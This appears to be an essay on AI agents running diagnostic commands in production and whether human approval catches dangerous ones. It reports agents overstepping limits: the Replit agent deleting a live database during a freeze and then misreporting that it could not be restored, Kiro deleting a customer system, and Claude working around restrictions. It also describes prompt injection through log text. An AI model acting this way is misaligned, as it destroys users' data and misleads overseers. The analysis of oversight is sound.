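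A person with broader access could have run the missing query. This is a good reason for an agent to hand over commands it lacks permission to run, but it doesn't require a person to run the rest. ARGUS already ran its own diagnostic queries with read-only credentials, and the engineers wanted to keep that as the default. They would consider letting ARGUS make changes only after it had been right for some time, beginning with a short list of permitted commands. None of them proposed full autonomy.

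## What harm a diagnostic command can do

Like Ptacek, the engineers who read ARGUS's reports distinguished investigating production from changing it. This distinction relies on investigation being harmless. Most diagnostic commands are harmless, but some standard debugging tools can harm the system they inspect.

### Purpose, permission and effect

When engineers call a command safe, they may be thinking of its purpose, its permissions or its effect. The purpose of a diagnostic command is to get information. Its permissions are what the credentials it runs with allow. Its effect is what it does when it runs, which may include using processor time, holding locks that make other work wait, altering data or revealing something secret.

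A computer runs a command as written, so the sender's good intentions don't limit the command's effects. Permissions can limit them, but read-only access mainly prevents changes to data and settings. It does much less to stop a command from overloading the system or exposing confidential data.

In the checkout incident, `helm history` is harmless in both purpose and effect because it only lists past releases, but the access it requires can be risky. Helm, the tool that installed checkout, normally stores its release records as Kubernetes secrets, the same kind of object in which many companies keep passwords. An account that can run `helm history` can therefore often read the password to the orders database as well.

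### Reads that hold up everyone else

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory to answer queries quickly. An online shop might use it to store customers' baskets. The Redis command `KEYS` lists every entry whose name matches a pattern, so `KEYS basket:*` would list all the baskets. The official documentation, Redis' *KEYS*, says the command is intended for debugging but recommends extreme care in production because it may ruin performance on a large database.

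Redis has to check every name it holds to find the matches, even if only three match. An entry-level laptop can check a million names in 40 milliseconds. At that rate, 100 million would take four seconds. No customer could open a basket during that time, because `KEYS` blocks all other commands until it finishes. Dragonfly's *redis get all keys in python*, a guide from a competing database company, explains that this happens because Redis is single-threaded.

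Read-only access wouldn't prevent this, since `KEYS` only reads. Redis sorts its commands into categories that administrators can allow or forbid, and `KEYS` belongs to both the "read" category and the "dangerous" one. An account with permission for all read commands could run it unless an administrator also excluded the dangerous ones. The usual alternative is `SCAN`, which goes through the names in small batches and lets other commands run in between. Upstash, which hosts Redis databases, makes `KEYS` return an error on any database with more than 100,000 entries.

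A heap dump can cause a similar stall. It is a copy of what a running program holds in memory, which engineers use to find out why the program keeps running out of memory. Oracle rates the impact of Java's heap dump command as high, depending on how much is in memory. By default, the command first requests a full garbage collection, in which Java discards data the program no longer needs. The program can then pause again while Java goes through what is left, according to Simplified Guide's *How to create a Java heap dump on Linux*.

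These pauses can last long enough for customers to notice. Atlassian's *How to capture Java Heap dumps before Full GC in Jira* includes a log in which three full garbage collections in quick succession stopped the program for 6.66, 7.31 and 2.55 seconds. They happened because the program's memory was almost full, not because of a heap dump, but that is also when an engineer is most likely to want a dump. If a copy of checkout stopped responding for that long, Kubernetes might treat it as failed and restart it, which would erase the evidence the engineer wanted.

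Whether read-only access prevents a heap dump depends on what "read-only" covers. Oracle lists the permission required for a heap dump as "monitor", the same one required for a brief summary of memory use. On the machine itself, the tool must run as the same Linux user as the program. An agent limited to logs and metrics couldn't take a heap dump, but an agent that could log in as that user could take one and probably do worse. Close inspection can be less disruptive. Oracle's *Diagnostic Tools* describes JDK Mission Control, which also monitors Java programs, as having a very small overhead and being suitable for production.

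On a network router, a diagnostic command can do harm by producing too much output. A `debug` command makes the router print a message whenever a certain kind of event occurs, until somebody turns it off. An older Cisco manual, *Using Debug Commands*, warns that this output gets high priority on the processor and can make the router unusable. The riskiest version is `debug all`, which turns on every kind of message.

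Sending debug messages to the console, a port for connecting to the router directly, uses the most processing power, while storing them in the router's memory uses the least. Cisco's *Important Information on Debug Commands* warns that equipment may freeze intermittently if log messages overload the console port. Cisco recommends debugging when traffic is light and few people are using the network, but an on-call engineer can rarely wait for that.

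Restricted access helps here because `debug` works only in the router's privileged mode. But `show logging`, which only displays messages the router has already stored, also requires that mode, so an account without it can't read the router's log.

### A measurement that runs the statement

The shop's orders database uses PostgreSQL. If a statement is slow, an engineer can put `EXPLAIN` in front of it to see PostgreSQL's plan for running it and an estimate of the work involved. This doesn't run the statement. Adding `ANALYZE` gives actual timings, but PostgreSQL has to run the statement to get them. PostgreSQL's documentation page *EXPLAIN* warns that the database discards any rows a query would have returned, but all other side effects happen as usual.

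Suppose a nightly job that deletes abandoned orders has become slow, and an engineer wants to know why:

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'abandoned';`

The database returns a neat breakdown of where the time went, and the orders are gone.

To avoid this, PostgreSQL's documentation suggests running the command inside a transaction and then rolling it back. That restores the orders, but until the rollback, any other program that tries to change one of them has to wait. Measuring also adds work, so a statement can sometimes take much longer than normal. If a slow query is straining the database, using `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on it means running it again.

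Read-only access helps most in this example. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` if the statement would delete rows from an ordinary table. It still allows the slow query, and it "does not prevent all writes to disk." An engineer can make read-only the default for a session, but a later command can override that default for a single transaction, so it is much safer to give the agent an account that has no permission to delete orders.

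### Answers that contain secrets

Some commands put almost no load on a system and change nothing, but return information that shouldn't leave it. The last query in the checkout incident counted connections by program and state. `SELECT * FROM pg_stat_activity` would have been quicker to write, but it would also have requested the text of each connection's latest query, which might contain a customer's email address. PostgreSQL hides this text from ordinary accounts, but accounts set up for monitoring can often see it.

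Other commands print credentials directly. An engineer who suspects that checkout has an outdated database password might run `kubectl get secret orders-db -o yaml`. This prints the password in base64, which anyone can decode in a second. The command changes nothing, so read-only access would block it only if whoever set up the account had excluded secrets from that access.

A heap dump can expose sensitive data as well as pause the application. Simplified Guide warns that the file may contain passwords, session data or customer records, and recommends writing it to a restricted location. A company that learns of a leak can replace the passwords, but customer details such as addresses stay exposed.

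### Two outages before AI agents

Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021 began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the company's own worldwide network connecting its data centers. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable or update a router. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day, a command meant to assess how much backbone capacity was available instead took down every connection in the backbone and cut off the data centers. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands to prevent mistakes, but a bug stopped it from blocking this one.

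The loss of the backbone then triggered a second failure. Facebook's DNS servers, which the internet uses to find the company's sites, withdraw their network routes if they can't reach the data centers, because this normally means something is wrong with their connection. With the whole backbone down, they all withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them even though they were still working.

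Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) reports that the outage lasted more than five hours and also took down Instagram and WhatsApp. Engineers couldn't use their remote management tools, and the DNS failure had disabled many of their usual investigation tools. Technicians had to get through the data centers' physical security and debug the systems on site. They then had to restore traffic carefully, because a sudden jump in power use could have endangered the electrical systems.

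Facebook didn't disclose the exact command or the bug, or make clear whether a person typed the command. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* attributes the command to the system that manages backbone capacity. The command's purpose was diagnostic, but Facebook's own account also calls it a "change", and it must have run with enough authority to disconnect the network. Credentials that could only read the routers' status would probably have prevented the outage.

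The February 28, 2017 outage of Amazon S3, a storage service that many websites and other Amazon services depend on, also began during routine work, but with a different kind of command. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the S3 team was investigating why its billing system was slow. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorized team member following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used.

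The team member had entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended. Some supported the index that records where every stored object is, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. AWS had to restart both systems completely, which it hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 didn't return to normal until 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the individual entries on its public status page because the page's controls depended on S3.

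The command was part of a diagnostic investigation, but its purpose was to remove servers, so read-only credentials would have blocked it. Having a person run it didn't help, even though that person was authorized and following a procedure. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, drew a similar lesson from Facebook's outage, telling Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such large consequences.

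### When an agent asks the questions

`KEYS` does the same damage whether an engineer or an agent runs it, but an agent can send many more commands in the same time. Requiring an engineer to read and paste each command crudely limits that rate. Suppose an outage sets off alerts in ten services, and each alert starts an agent that makes 40 queries, a plausible number given the tests by Lu and colleagues. That adds 400 queries to the shop's logs, metrics and databases within a few minutes, while engineers are trying to use them.

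Sending queries in parallel can make this worse. If an agent tries five `KEYS` patterns at once on the large Redis database, Redis runs them one after another, so customers could face up to 20 seconds of stalls instead of four. An agent might also repeat a query that seems to have timed out when the database is still running the first attempt.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents an execution budget as well as a list of permitted tools. In its example investigation, the agent makes only a few queries, chosen to distinguish between possible causes. This is also good diagnostic practice, though it gives up some of the broad searching that Palcuie values in Claude.

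An agent also copies data to more places. Whatever a query returns becomes part of the model's input, so if another company runs the model, any customer data in the result leaves the shop's systems. Some of it may appear in the agent's report, where everyone in the incident channel can read it.

Requiring a person to run the commands doesn't remove this problem, because pasting the output into a chat sends it to the same provider. The person could delete a password first, but software can also remove recognizable secrets before the model receives them. Both can miss secrets, and hiding too much would make an agent less useful. For example, Claude uncovered the New Year's Eve fraud partly because it could examine what customers had sent.

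Logs bring a further risk because some of their text comes from strangers. A shop's logs may record what visitors type into the search box or enter as their names. A model receives this text in the same form as its instructions and can't always tell the two apart, so text in a log could change what an agent does next. In the 2026 conference talk *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko warned that this could cause an agent to leak credentials or customer data. Bilal and colleagues also list compromised operational evidence among the threats to such systems.

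Read-only access limits the damage. An agent misled by something it reads in a log can't delete orders from a database it can't write to. But it could still blame the wrong service, run a command that overloads production, or reveal a secret if it has any way of sending information out.

The safety case for human execution is stronger when the model reads untrusted text than in the earlier examples. If text in a log misleads the model, a person still has to run the model's next command. The protection depends on whether that person notices anything wrong.

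### Classifying commands by load, reversibility and sensitivity

Java's manual already labels diagnostic commands as low, medium or high impact. In the recent version reproduced in Arch Linux's *jcmd openjdk26.1*, listing the code waiting to be compiled is low impact, and gathering statistics on the program's memory is high impact. Reporting the compiler's own memory use is medium impact, because the length of the pause it causes depends on how much code Java has compiled.

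These labels help engineers judge load, but they don't cover every risk. The manual also rates a command that removes one of the compiler's settings as low, even though it makes a change, probably a small one. An engineer can tell from the "high" label on a heap dump to expect a pause, but not that the file contains passwords.

A fuller classification would rate each command on three scales:

- **Load** is low if the cost stays small however large the system is, medium if it grows with the amount of data but shouldn't stop other work, and high if the command could block or pause a service.
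- **Reversibility** depends on what remains after the command finishes: nothing, something the team can undo, or something permanent.
- **Sensitivity** is low if the output describes only the state of the system, medium if it might include personal data, and high if it is likely to include credentials or customer records.

For the online shop, the ratings might look like this:

| Command | Load | Reversibility | Sensitivity | Would read-only access prevent the harm? |
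|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the copies of checkout | Low | Nothing to undo | Low | Little harm to prevent |
| Count database connections by program and state | Low | Nothing to undo | Low | Little harm to prevent |
| Read the last 15 minutes of checkout's log | Low | A leak of personal data is permanent | Medium | No |
| Print the database password | Low | The team can replace the password | High | Only if the account can't read secrets |
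| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on a slow query that only reads | Medium | Nothing to undo | Low | No |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on a deletion | Medium | Permanent without a rollback or backup | Low | Yes |
| `KEYS` on 100 million entries | High | The stall ends by itself | Medium, if names identify customers | No, unless the account also excludes dangerous commands |
| Heap dump of checkout | High | The pause ends by itself, but a leak may be permanent | High | Not if "read-only" includes permission to monitor |
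| `debug all` on a router | High | Someone must turn it off, if the router still responds | Medium | Yes, if the account lacks privileged mode |

A team should judge a command by its worst rating, since a command that runs quickly can still print a password. The ratings also depend on the target and the options. `KEYS` is harmless on a test database with a thousand entries. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` might deserve a high rating for load on a query that reads a billion rows.

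Somebody therefore has to find out what a command does before rating it, by reading its documentation or trying it on a test copy. A team that rated commands by purpose alone would probably have put Facebook's capacity check in the top row.

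## Whether the person running a command catches a bad one

`KEYS` would stall the shop's baskets whether an agent sent it or an engineer pasted it. The safety argument for human execution is that the engineer would spot the danger first. That requires the engineer to read the command before running it, understand what it will do, and know why that is a bad idea on this system. The engineer must then refuse to run it, perhaps at 3:00 a.m. with customers waiting, and after the AI's other suggestions that night have all been right.

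The check fails if any of these four steps fails. An engineer who succeeded at each step 80% of the time would stop only about 41% of bad commands (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Understanding a command can be much harder than reading it. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` contains the word "delete", but an engineer who thinks `EXPLAIN` only describes a statement may still run it. `KEYS basket:*` looks harmless, and to see the danger the engineer has to know that it blocks other commands and that this database holds 100 million entries. The AI probably knows about the blocking better than the engineer does, but it may not know how large the database is.

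A command can also be bad without damaging anything. If the AI searches checkout's log for the wrong hour, it will find no errors and may conclude that checkout is healthy. An engineer who is looking only for damage will let that search through. To catch it, they would have to doubt the AI's whole line of investigation.

### Nurses with a misleading AI

People who work with automated advice tend to accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. In 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published an experiment that measured how much an AI helps people when it is right and how much it hinders them when it is wrong.

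AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training. For each case, participants saw the patient's vital signs, lab results and basic details, then rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good judge would rate emergencies high and all other cases low.

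Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both together.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases unaided. For example, if they rated emergencies four points higher than other patients without AI, a 100% loss would erase that difference.

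Because the losses were larger than the gains, an AI like this would need to be right roughly 59% to 69% of the time to break even, if every prediction were either the most accurate kind or the most misleading kind. Many AI systems can reach that accuracy, but Morey and colleagues warn that a good average can hide rare, severe failures.

Their results count against the idea that a person will make up for what an AI lacks. Participants and the algorithm had different strengths, and people working alone easily handled some cases that were hard for the algorithm. But when participants saw a misleading prediction with one of those cases, they got it wrong too, even though they had the knowledge to correct it.

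Adding explanatory annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference either, even when the data they highlighted didn't support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo told Ohio State University "swept everything else away." Annotations without the prediction had a similar but weaker effect on people's judgment.

Participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and Morey and colleagues think that seeing it changed how participants thought about the patient. The researchers don't blame laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI. If they're right, telling engineers to be more careful may not achieve much.

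### From hospital monitoring to incidents

An on-call engineer reading an agent's report is in a similar position to these nurses. In the checkout incident, the report might name the reporting job as the cause, with 90% confidence, above a table showing 84 stuck connections that belong to checkout. The experiment suggests that the engineer could easily give the stated cause more weight than the table.

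The experiment differs from production operations in important ways. The nurses had to judge each patient from what was on the screen, while an engineer can run another query. Their AI gave a percentage and some highlights, whereas a language model can give a written explanation, which could be easier to check or more persuasive when it's wrong. The experiment also tested whether people accept a bad diagnosis, which isn't quite the same as whether they notice a destructive command.

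Experience may offer some protection against bad advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds with AI advice. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect advice made people less accurate. Those with longer work experience were less susceptible to the incorrect advice. Morey and colleagues, however, write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

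People are also slow to adjust how much they rely on an AI to match its accuracy. Tajima reanalyzed an experiment by Lu and Yin in which 466 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Their final answers agreed with the AI about 64% of the time when it was 50% accurate and about 66% of the time when it was 80% accurate. Some of that agreement must have been coincidence, and predicting the outcome of speed dates differs greatly from debugging a database.

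Tajima offers a simple formula for what this does to decisions. Let *R* be how often a person follows the AI, *A* how often the AI is right, and *p* how often the person is right without it. The share of wrong decisions is then:

*R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and an engineer working unaided is right 70% of the time. If the engineer follows the agent in nine cases out of ten, they will be wrong 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the agent alone. Occasionally overruling the agent raises the error rate here because, in the formula, the engineer is no more likely to overrule it when it's wrong. The safety argument depends on engineers overruling the agent more often when it's wrong than when it's right, which the nurses in the Ohio State experiment mostly couldn't do.

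### How often people approve an agent's commands

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

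An approval rate alone can't show that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were fine, approving 97% of them could be right. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are evidently reading them. Many probably reject a plan because they want something else, not because they caught a danger.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more requests.

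Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate model that judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
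| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a veto from either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. The testers would therefore have added about half a percentage point to the classifier's own rate. They refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they weren't making up for its misses.

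Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no history with the test environment and little reason to care about it, whereas an on-call engineer may have run a production system for years and be afraid of breaking it. I expect that engineer to catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because a long investigation also involves dozens of harmless commands before a harmful one.

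Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

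As a rough estimate, if one suggested command in a thousand is dangerous and engineers catch 13.6% of those, they have to run about 7,350 commands by hand for each dangerous one they catch. At the 45 seconds of handling per command assumed earlier, that takes about 92 hours. If they caught half of the dangerous commands, each catch would take 25 hours. That might still be worthwhile if the command would have deleted every order, but an account without permission to delete orders would prevent the same loss with no delay.

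### From approving each step to interrupting

People who tire of approving commands often let them run unapproved. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and Anthropic considers most of those rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

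Experienced users still supervise, however. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder about Anthropic's research, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

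Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent work on its own intervenes when it goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, these users move from being in the loop to being on it. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. A programmer who interrupts late can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but an engineer who interrupts a deletion in production may be unable to recover what was deleted.

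Some users choose how to supervise based on what the work could affect. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automatic check for all of his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews another person's code for him, he goes back to checking each review himself.

### Pasting a command or clicking to approve it

Pasting a command into a terminal may make people pay more attention than clicking, which is what Anthropic measured. That would support human execution, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two.

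Pasting a command by hand may help an engineer catch a bad one, since it takes longer than clicking and having to pick the right terminal might prompt a closer look. But people can also do this by habit. Typing out an AI's code by hand didn't notably help the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learn it, though the study tested learning rather than vigilance.

Pasting a command into an ordinary terminal can also remove a safeguard, because the command bypasses the agent's own checks and runs with whatever access the engineer has. For example, Anthropic's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. To carry one out anyway, a user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. Fraudsters exploit the same lack of checks by persuading people to paste harmful commands into their own computers.

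A company could settle the question with a drill in which all the engineers get the same simulated incident and the same AI, but half paste the commands and half click to approve them. One command would do obvious damage on a real system. It should come late in the drill, after dozens of harmless ones, because Anthropic's testers were least attentive at that point.

### Advice that exposed data at Meta

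In March 2026, an employee at Meta caused a serious security incident by following an AI agent's advice. The Information first reported the incident after seeing internal messages and an incident report. The employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval.

The answer was wrong. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, acting on it exposed large amounts of company and user data for about two hours to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled any user data.

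Much of the coverage called the agent "rogue" because it had posted without permission. The engineer might have noticed the mistake if the agent had asked first, but the exposure happened only after a person carried out the agent's advice. A human-execution requirement sets up the same arrangement, in which the agent advises and a person acts. Removing the agent's access to Meta's systems would have made no difference once somebody with access had decided to follow its advice.

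The employee also knew that the advice came from a machine. Meta pointed out that a disclaimer said so and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they understood. ITPro ran the story under the headline *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, but Meta hasn't published the advice, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have seen the problem. The advice may have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know how that system controlled access.

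### What an engineer may know that an agent doesn't

The best argument for a human check is that the person may know something that isn't in any system the agent can query. For example, an engineer may remember that the team stopped restarting all copies of the checkout service together after the empty caches overloaded the database one night last year. If nobody wrote this down, the agent will have no reason to avoid suggesting that restart.

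Users also know what they meant. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). Claude tried to delete the shared copies on the server, though the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own machine. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized, the classifier missed 17%, usually because it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

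This explains why the company that found human reviewers performed so poorly still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production. An attentive person who knows the system can catch things that a classifier can't. The testers didn't know the system, and after dozens of routine requests they weren't very attentive.

Some evidence suggests that knowing the subject helps people recover when an agent runs into problems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, including which commands to run. In sessions that had run into errors or failed tests, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Expertise meant how well the user knew the task at hand, not seniority. The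 gap remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and success isn't the same as safety.

Knowing more only helps if the engineer is alert enough to use that knowledge. In a hypothetical case, an agent wakes the on-call engineer at 3:00 a.m. and asks for permission to reboot every server in Amsterdam. It suspects the latest release, and rebooting has fixed similar trouble before. The engineer agrees and goes back to bed. The actual cause is a feature that a colleague switched on, which fills the logs with alarming but harmless messages. The reboot disconnects customers, who had not noticed any problem until then.

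Making the engineer paste the reboot command would probably not have prevented this, because they had no reason to doubt the diagnosis. The agent could have given them one by stating in its request that purchases were succeeding at the normal rate, and that the messages began when the feature was switched on, not when the release went out. It could also have listed what it hadn't checked and offered to reboot a single server first.

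The order in which people see information may also matter. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier so that Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorized actions when it could read both the explanations and the output of earlier commands. People usually read the agent's explanation first, as the engineer did here. Seeing the proposed action and the state of the service before the agent's reasoning might help them form their own view, though the nurses' experience with annotations suggests that a better display may not help much.

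### Who answers for a command

Some people want a person to run every command, even if that person catches few mistakes, because somebody must be accountable for what happens in production. An AI can't lose its job or make amends to a customer. When a Hacker News commenter raised the issue of responsibility, Ptacek agreed that people had to take it. But that doesn't mean they have to run every command themselves.

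An engineer who is accountable for a command should be able to explain why they ran it and what they expected to happen. Someone who chose the command can usually do this, but someone who pasted the fourteenth of 20 suggestions may only be able to say that the AI recommended it. The system's records will show who ran the command, but not whether that person had a realistic chance of spotting a problem with it.

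The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to make sense of a confusing situation.

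Meta's response to its incident comes close to this pattern. The spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks." Futurism read this as shifting the blame to human error. The engineer had some control, since nobody forced them to follow the advice. But Meta had given its staff an agent that could post wrong answers without approval, and ran a system in which one employee's mistake could expose that much data.

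Crootof and colleagues describe a related mistake by lawmakers, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers worried about an algorithm's weaknesses add a person who is supposed to be strong where the algorithm is weak, but they forget that the combination creates its own problems. The nurses, for example, were better than the algorithm at some cases until they saw its predictions.

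Letting an agent query freely doesn't remove the crumple zone, because a company could just as easily blame an engineer for accepting a report on queries that ran while they were asleep. Whatever the law requires, it would be fairer to hold people responsible for the decisions they control. An engineer who approves a rollback can answer for that choice if they had the time and evidence to question it, and whoever gave the agent its credentials can answer for what those credentials allowed.

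Whom the company blames also affects whether it fixes the problem. If it blames the engineer who pasted `KEYS` during an outage, it may tell everyone to read commands more carefully and leave the database account's permissions unchanged. If it asks why a diagnostic account could run `KEYS` on 100 million entries, it can block the command for both engineers and agents.

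## Setting permissions and approvals for agents in production

To keep an agent from running `KEYS` on a database with 100 million entries, a team can tell it not to, have software reject the command before it reaches the database, or give the agent a database account without permission to run it. Only the last two methods enforce the restriction, and they differ in which commands they let through.

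### What each control guarantees

| Control | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing, though a model usually follows it | The model misreads it, or gives more weight to fixing the incident |
| List of blocked commands | Software rejects any command that matches | A different command has the same effect |
| List of allowed commands | Software rejects anything else | An allowed command has a harmful option, or the agent can't run a useful query |
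| Separate read-only credentials | The database or cloud service refuses changes | A query overloads the system or reveals a secret |
| Rate limit | The agent can't exceed a set number of queries | A single query does the damage |
| Dry run | A preview of a change before it happens | Conditions change after the preview, or nobody reads it |
| Approval of a whole plan | A person has consented to the listed steps | An early step has an unexpected result, and the later ones no longer make sense |
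| Emergency stop | The agent takes no further actions | The harm has already happened |

A list of blocked commands can miss harmful ones. For example, a pattern that blocks `rm` doesn't stop `find /var/data -delete`, which also removes files. mrkaran.dev's *Building an LLM-Assisted Incident Investigation Tool* describes a terminal tool that checks each command against text patterns and rejects `sudo`, `rm`, service restarts and AWS commands that create or delete resources. The tool's developer regards these patterns as protection against accidents, not as a security boundary, and considers read-only credentials the real defense.

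A list of allowed commands fails more safely than a list of blocked ones, because a command that nobody thought of doesn't run. But the list has to specify whole operations, not only program names. If a team allows `psql` so the agent can count connections, and the account it uses can write to the database, the agent can also delete every order.

When an agent's credentials limit what it can do, the system that receives its commands enforces the limit. An orders database, for example, only has to check whether the agent's account has permission to delete orders, not whether a command is dangerous.

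Some systems make it hard to separate read access from write access. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, a layer of software that routes requests between services. The same interface can show how traffic from the checkout service reaches the payments service or redirect it, so they argue that the two kinds of access must stay separate.

Read-only access does little to limit the load an agent's queries put on a database, so a team needs other limits too. For the orders database, it could cap the agent's account at three simultaneous connections, which PostgreSQL would enforce. This would have mattered in the checkout incident, when the database was already short of connections. A time limit on each query is weaker than a connection cap if the team sets it only as the account's default, because PostgreSQL lets any session change that setting.

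Dry runs are mainly for changes, but plain `EXPLAIN` serves a similar purpose when an agent is diagnosing a slow deletion. If the team needs real timings, the agent can run `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` on a copy of the database without deleting a real order. In December 2026, MarketBeat reported that AWS was previewing a feature that gives agents isolated copies of a production database and masks sensitive data.

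Approving a whole plan interrupts people less often than approving each command. People may also read plans more carefully, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single commands. The software still has to limit the agent to what the plan contains. According to AWS's *Document history*, operators can now run the company's mitigation plans one stage at a time, stop them partway and roll back changes. This lets an operator reconsider if the first stage has an unexpected result.

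An emergency stop has to be fast. According to MarketBeat, Delta Air Lines built one that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. A single deletion could still finish before the block takes effect.

### Two deletions in production

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Unlike a withheld permission, an instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it, so it's least reliable when the model is already making mistakes.

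In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but the freeze did not remove the agent's ability to delete production data.

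The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced several changes, including a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss work with the agent without risking their code, and automatic separation of development and production databases. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying the separation would "prevent this categorically." Separation is the stronger protection if the agent has no production credentials, because then it can't delete production data.

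The second case involved Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

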